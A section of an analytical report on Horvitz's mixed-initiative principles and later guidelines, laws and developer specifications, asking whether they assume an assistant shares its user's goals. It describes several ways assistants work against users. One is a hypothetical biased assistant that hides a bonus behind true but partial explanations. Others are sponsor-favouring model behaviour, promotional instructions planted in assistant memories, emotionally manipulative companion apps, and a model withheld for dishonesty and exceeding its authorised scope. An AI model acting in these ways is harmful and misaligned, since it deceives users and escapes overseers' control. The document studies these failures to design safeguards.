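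Principle 8 depends on the shared-goal assumption because the system limits its own actions according to the uncertainty it reports. The principle is still good advice for making an honest assistant less clumsy. Permissions protect the user whatever the assistant's goal, if they have no gaps. They supplement the principle but can't reproduce its fine adjustments.

Principle 9 works only if the user can see the errors and the errors have not been selected, on purpose or through training, to escape the user's usual checks. Complete records from outside the assistant, random checks, and a checker with no stake in the result help to meet this condition. An organisation can test its reviewers by having a colleague put known errors into finished work and counting how many the reviewers find. The colleague should put some errors where reviewers seldom look, since a test with errors only in the obvious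 places would overstate how much protection the review gives.

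## Whether later guidelines keep the assumption

Horvitz's principles became a starting point for later advice on designing AI products. Most of that advice still assumes that the system shares the user's goals, or doesn't address whether it does. Attempts to ensure that the system shares those goals, rather than assume it, have come mainly from a theory of delegation, from law and from AI developers.

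### The 18 guidelines of 2019

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gives 18 guidelines for designers of products that use AI. Horvitz was one of its 13 authors, and it marked the twentieth anniversary of his 1999 paper.

The team collected 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research papers, and sorted them into 35 concepts. They dropped those that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then looked for examples of these in 13 products, and merged, split or removed guidelines until they had 18. Next, 49 people who worked in or studied interface design searched 20 popular products for cases where a product followed or broke each guideline. After cleaning the data, the team had 313 examples of products following a guideline and 277 of products breaking one.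 Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wordings of nine guidelines and preferred the new wording for eight.

Horvitz had illustrated his principles with a single program, so this was a much broader test. It showed that designers could understand the guidelines and recognise them in products, but it didn't measure whether users are better off when designers follow them.

Amershi and colleagues write that eight of the guidelines correspond to principles from 1999, but they don't list them. Judging by the wording, the eight are probably these:

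| 1999 principle | 2019 guideline |
|---|---|
| 3, attention and timing | 3, time services based on context |
| 6, starting the service | 7, make it easy to start |
| 6 and 7, stopping and refusing | 8, make it easy to dismiss |
| 9, refining results | 9, make it easy to correct |
| 5 and 8, asking or doing less when unsure | 10, ask or do less when in doubt |
| 10, manners | 5, match social norms |
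| 11, recent interactions | 12, remember recent interactions |
| 12, learning by observation | 13, learn from user behaviour |

They deliberately left out principle 4, on weighing costs and benefits, because they wanted guidelines that a reviewer could check by inspecting the interface, and engineers build that weighing into the underlying model. This is sensible for a checklist, but it removed the rule in which Horvitz had specified that the value must be "for the user". The same test would have excluded any guideline about the system's aims, because a reviewer who sees LookOut display a needless calendar can't tell whether it guessed badly or its makers earned a bonus for displaying it.

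None of the 18 guidelines addresses a system whose aims differ from the user's, though some of the new ones might help a little. Under guideline 11, the system should let users find out why it did what it did. A biased LookOut could comply by saying that the message mentions a meeting tomorrow, which would be true but leave out the bonus. Under guideline 18, the system should tell users when it gains or updates a capability, but a lower threshold for opening the calendar is not really a new capability.

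One participant in the study questioned the system's aims. Looking at a shop's recommendations, this person wrote, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me", and wondered whether the system was trying to sell them things they didn't need. The researchers counted such comments as evidence of missing explanations. They also noted that a provider may have business reasons not to explain, since website owners could use an explanation of how a search engine ranks pages to manipulate their rankings.

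More recent work often states openly that it leaves such questions out. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) build on both sets of advice and want users to be able to agree with an AI on what it should do and how, and then check the result. They say they limit their coverage of malicious or deceptive AI. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), which Horvitz co-wrote, excludes safety and ethical problems. A narrow scope is reasonable for a single paper, and readers know what is missing, but a designer who relied on all of this advice would still have no guidance for a system that serves someone other than its user.

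### Which principles designers adopted

In *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how designers used the 1999 principles in visual analytics, where people explore data through interactive charts. They selected 36 papers that presented a system or method and described it as mixed-initiative. Two of them read each paper and noted which of Horvitz's principles it followed. The counts come from their supplement.

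| Principle | Systems that follow it |
|---|---|
| 9, refining results | 19 |
| 1, added value | 16 |
| 12, learning by observation | 5 |
| 3, attention and timing | 4 |
| 6, starting and stopping | 4 |
| 7, limiting the cost of wrong guesses | 3 |
| 11, recent interactions | 3 |
| 2, uncertainty about goals | 1 |
| 4, costs and benefits | 1 |
| 5, asking the user | 1 |
| 8, matching precision to certainty | 0 |
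| 10, manners | 0 |

These counts are rough. Before the two readers of a paper discussed it, their lists of principles overlapped by only 45% on average, the lowest agreement on any of the seven features they recorded. For a charting tool called Voyager 2, one reader listed one principle and the other five. A low count may also mean that designers followed a principle without writing about it, which seems especially likely for manners.

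Still, the pattern makes sense given what the systems did. About half gave the analyst a few options to choose from. Such a system seldom acts unasked, so its designers have less need to calculate when an interruption is worthwhile. Monadjemi and colleagues expect the neglected principles to matter more as systems gain autonomy, and they specifically mention stop controls and safeguards against poor actions.

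Principle 1 was popular, but only eight of the 36 papers compared the mixed-initiative system with a person or a program doing the task alone. In most papers, the claim of added value rested on interviews, case studies or the designers' own reasoning. This may do no harm in a research tool, because its makers usually gain little from steering an analyst. A company that sells what its assistant recommends has more reason to overstate the assistant's value.

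The review's wording also keeps the shared-goal assumption, describing people and software as contributing to a "shared task". Monadjemi and colleagues trace the idea back to Victor Riley's 1989 model, in which machines and operators act together to accomplish a shared goal. A second review, *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), covers 90 systems and describes humans and AI agents as "equal partners".

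Monadjemi and colleagues found no system that explicitly set or clarified the analyst's goal, but they note that recommendations may do this implicitly. For example, an analyst who sees four suggested charts about sales by region may begin to investigate regions, even though the problem is with prices.

### Whether better goal inference would be enough

A designer might defend the later guidelines by arguing that assistants misunderstand users far more often than they serve goals users don't share. If most failures are misunderstandings, better inference will help more users than safeguards against hidden interests.

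Much of the evidence supports this. In the memory tests by Li and colleagues, assistants often failed to follow a preference even when they were given the correct one and had no incentive to ignore it. A fifth of Gumbo's suggestions were on the right track but badly executed. Nearly half the people who tried Operator or Manus ran into an operational error. By contrast, most of the evidence of divergence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to favour a sponsor. Those experiments show how models respond to such instructions, but not how often companies give them.

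Divergence also occurs in products that people use. Microsoft found 31 companies inserting promotional instructions into assistants' memories, and five of six companion apps used emotional manipulation in a sizable share of their replies when users said goodbye. None of these studies counted both errors and divergence in the same product, so they don't show how much more common errors are.

User complaints won't settle the question either, because they make diverging goals look rarer than they are. When a biased LookOut opens a calendar the user doesn't need, the user reports it as a bad guess. Providers could get better evidence by varying the commission on their own products, as Wu and colleagues did in their experiment, and letting outsiders check the results.

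The total harm from a type of failure depends on how severe each failure is as well as how often it happens. Suppose that 95 of an assistant's 100 failures are needless calendars, from each of which the user loses 0.6, and the other five are bad loans, from each of which the user loses 20. The total loss is 57 from the calendars and 100 from the loans. But when the private benefit is slight, as in the LookOut example with b at 0.1, the user loses very little, and improving the classifier would probably do more good than removing the bias.

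The argument from frequency is therefore a good reason to spend most engineering effort on inference, but it doesn't justify omitting safeguards, such as permissions, that protect against both problems.

### A mandate that the user can revoke

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes that an assistant should act only under a mandate, an authorisation that defines what it may do on someone's behalf and that this person can revoke. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

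Ferreira discusses personal assistants that run all day. In one example, an assistant notices three things almost at once: an urgent problem with a system at the user's work, several messages from relatives about something at school, and signs that the user has been sitting still for hours. It has to judge which to raise, when, and whether to stay silent. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. It is Horvitz's choice between acting, asking and waiting, extended to a person's whole life. Horvitz has the system decide by expected value, and Ferreira also requires the decision to fall within the user's mandate.

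If LookOut worked this way, the user might authorise it to read incoming mail, show the calendar and draft appointments, but not to save or send anything. LookOut would check an action against this list before comparing the probability with the threshold. Horvitz let users adjust how readily the program acted, and a mandate would also let them rule out actions, however high their expected value.

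Revoking an assistant's mandate ends its authority to act for the user but does not shut it down. Ferreira points out that the power to revoke and the power to shut down may belong to different parties. If a customer withdraws the mandate of an assistant that a vendor runs, the assistant keeps running until the vendor stops it. The revocation is only a request unless something else enforces it, such as an email service that cuts off the assistant's access.

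Users could verify the parts of a mandate that other software enforces by checking which permissions the email service has granted. They would need records to verify the rest. Ferreira wants an assistant's actions to be traceable, and also its decisions not to act. This would help users check omissions that never appear on a screen, but only if the assistant's own records are accurate.

A more serious difficulty is that a mandate limits the assistant's actions but not its reasons for them. A LookOut with permission to show the calendar could open it for every message and earn the bonus each time without exceeding its authority. A defender of the proposal could answer that the user can revoke the mandate on suspicion, without proving a motive, and that the mandate could forbid the assistant to consider payments. The right to revoke helps a user who notices that something is wrong. That ban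 is harder to enforce, because the user can't inspect the provider's accounts.

### A duty of loyalty

Courts and regulators can sometimes inspect those accounts. American law already requires a person who acts as someone else's agent to be loyal, which means acting for the other person's benefit and not taking secret payments from others. A program isn't a legal person and can't owe a duty, so proposals for AI and other online services generally place the duty on the company providing them.

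Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that companies which collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, they could not use what people tell them against those people. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader duty that would forbid companies to design digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them with their data. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, discussed earlier, extends the idea to how developers train models.

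In the United States these remain largely proposals. The Data Care Act, a Senate bill that would have imposed a duty of loyalty on online services, was introduced in 2018, 2021 and 2023 and lapsed each time. Some professions do owe the duty, even when their work is automated. In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that registered "robo-advisers", which give investment advice by algorithm, have the same fiduciary obligations as human advisers. But an adviser can often meet the duty by fully disclosing a conflict of interest and obtaining the client's informed consent. The ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives reason to doubt that disclosure is enough, since labels on sponsored titles had no significant effect on what readers chose.

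A strict duty of loyalty would turn Horvitz's words "for the user" into an obligation for LookOut's makers. They could still earn money from LookOut, but they couldn't lower the threshold to earn more if that harmed the user. If someone accused them of doing so, a court could demand the threshold, the terms of the bonus and the team's emails about both, to help establish whether the low threshold came from the bonus or from an honest belief that showing a calendar needlessly does little harm. A language model has no such threshold, but investigators could still examine its instructions, its training records and the provider's contracts with advertisers.

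Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection in 2019. Company directors already owe a duty to shareholders, who profit when users stay longer and see more advertising. If a company's business depends on that profit, they argued, its directors can't also be loyal to its users. Balkin replied that shareholders have no right to profits made by breaking the law, so once a duty to users is law, directors have to obey it as they do other regulations.

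Balkin's reply seems right as a matter of law, because a legislature can decide which duty comes first. But it leaves open how well a regulator could enforce a duty that cuts into a company's main source of income. A specific rule, such as a ban on taking commissions for loan recommendations, would be easier to enforce than a general demand for loyalty, but also easier for companies to work around.

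### Rules that developers publish

AI developers have begun to publish rules for how their models should behave, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Both companies revise these documents, so what follows refers to the 2025 editions of the Model Spec and the constitution published in January 2026.

Both documents distinguish between the company that develops the model, the business that builds a product on it, and the person who uses the product. In the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules come first, then the business's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic likewise gives businesses more trust than users by default. A business may narrow what the assistant does, for example by limiting it to cooking, but may not turn it against the user's basic interests.

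OpenAI forbids its models to steer users toward an agenda of their own, including by emphasising some facts and omitting others. It also tells them not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. Anthropic wants its model to consider harm the model's conduct might cause the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people.

Applied to the 1999 design, such rules would set the developer's private benefit to zero, but not that of a business customer, which may legitimately have an assistant promote its own products. An assistant that mentions a hotel's own restaurant is doing what guests expect, while one that recommends a payday loan to somebody in financial trouble is surely working against the user. The difficult cases fall in between, such as an assistant that recommends the more expensive of two flights.

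Outsiders can partly verify compliance by testing the models, as Wu and colleagues did with sponsored flights and loans. Claude 4.5 Opus came out before Anthropic's 2026 constitution, so its results can't show whether later models comply with that document. OpenAI had published its rules before it released GPT-5.1, but the model still recommended the sponsored flight in half of the trials. Whether this broke the rules is debatable, since the instructions came from a business. Publishing a rule evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it when a sponsor is involved. Outsiders also can't see the instructions that real businesses give, so they may be testing a model under conditions that its users never meet.

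Critics can fairly object that the developer writes the rules, trains the model, judges whether it complies and can change the rules at any time. A user who doubts the developer's motives gains little from a document the developer controls. The best reply is that publication gives everyone else a standard to hold the company to. Researchers can report violations, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Developers also sometimes act on such standards to their own disadvantage, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its honesty and its failure to stay within its authorised scope.

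This reply is convincing for a definite promise, such as OpenAI's promise that advertisers' payments won't influence ChatGPT's answers. It is weaker for an aim that affects each conversation only slightly. If a model mentioned its developer's products in 3% of conversations instead of 2%, no user would notice. A researcher who sampled 1,000 conversations at each rate would expect 30 mentions versus 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
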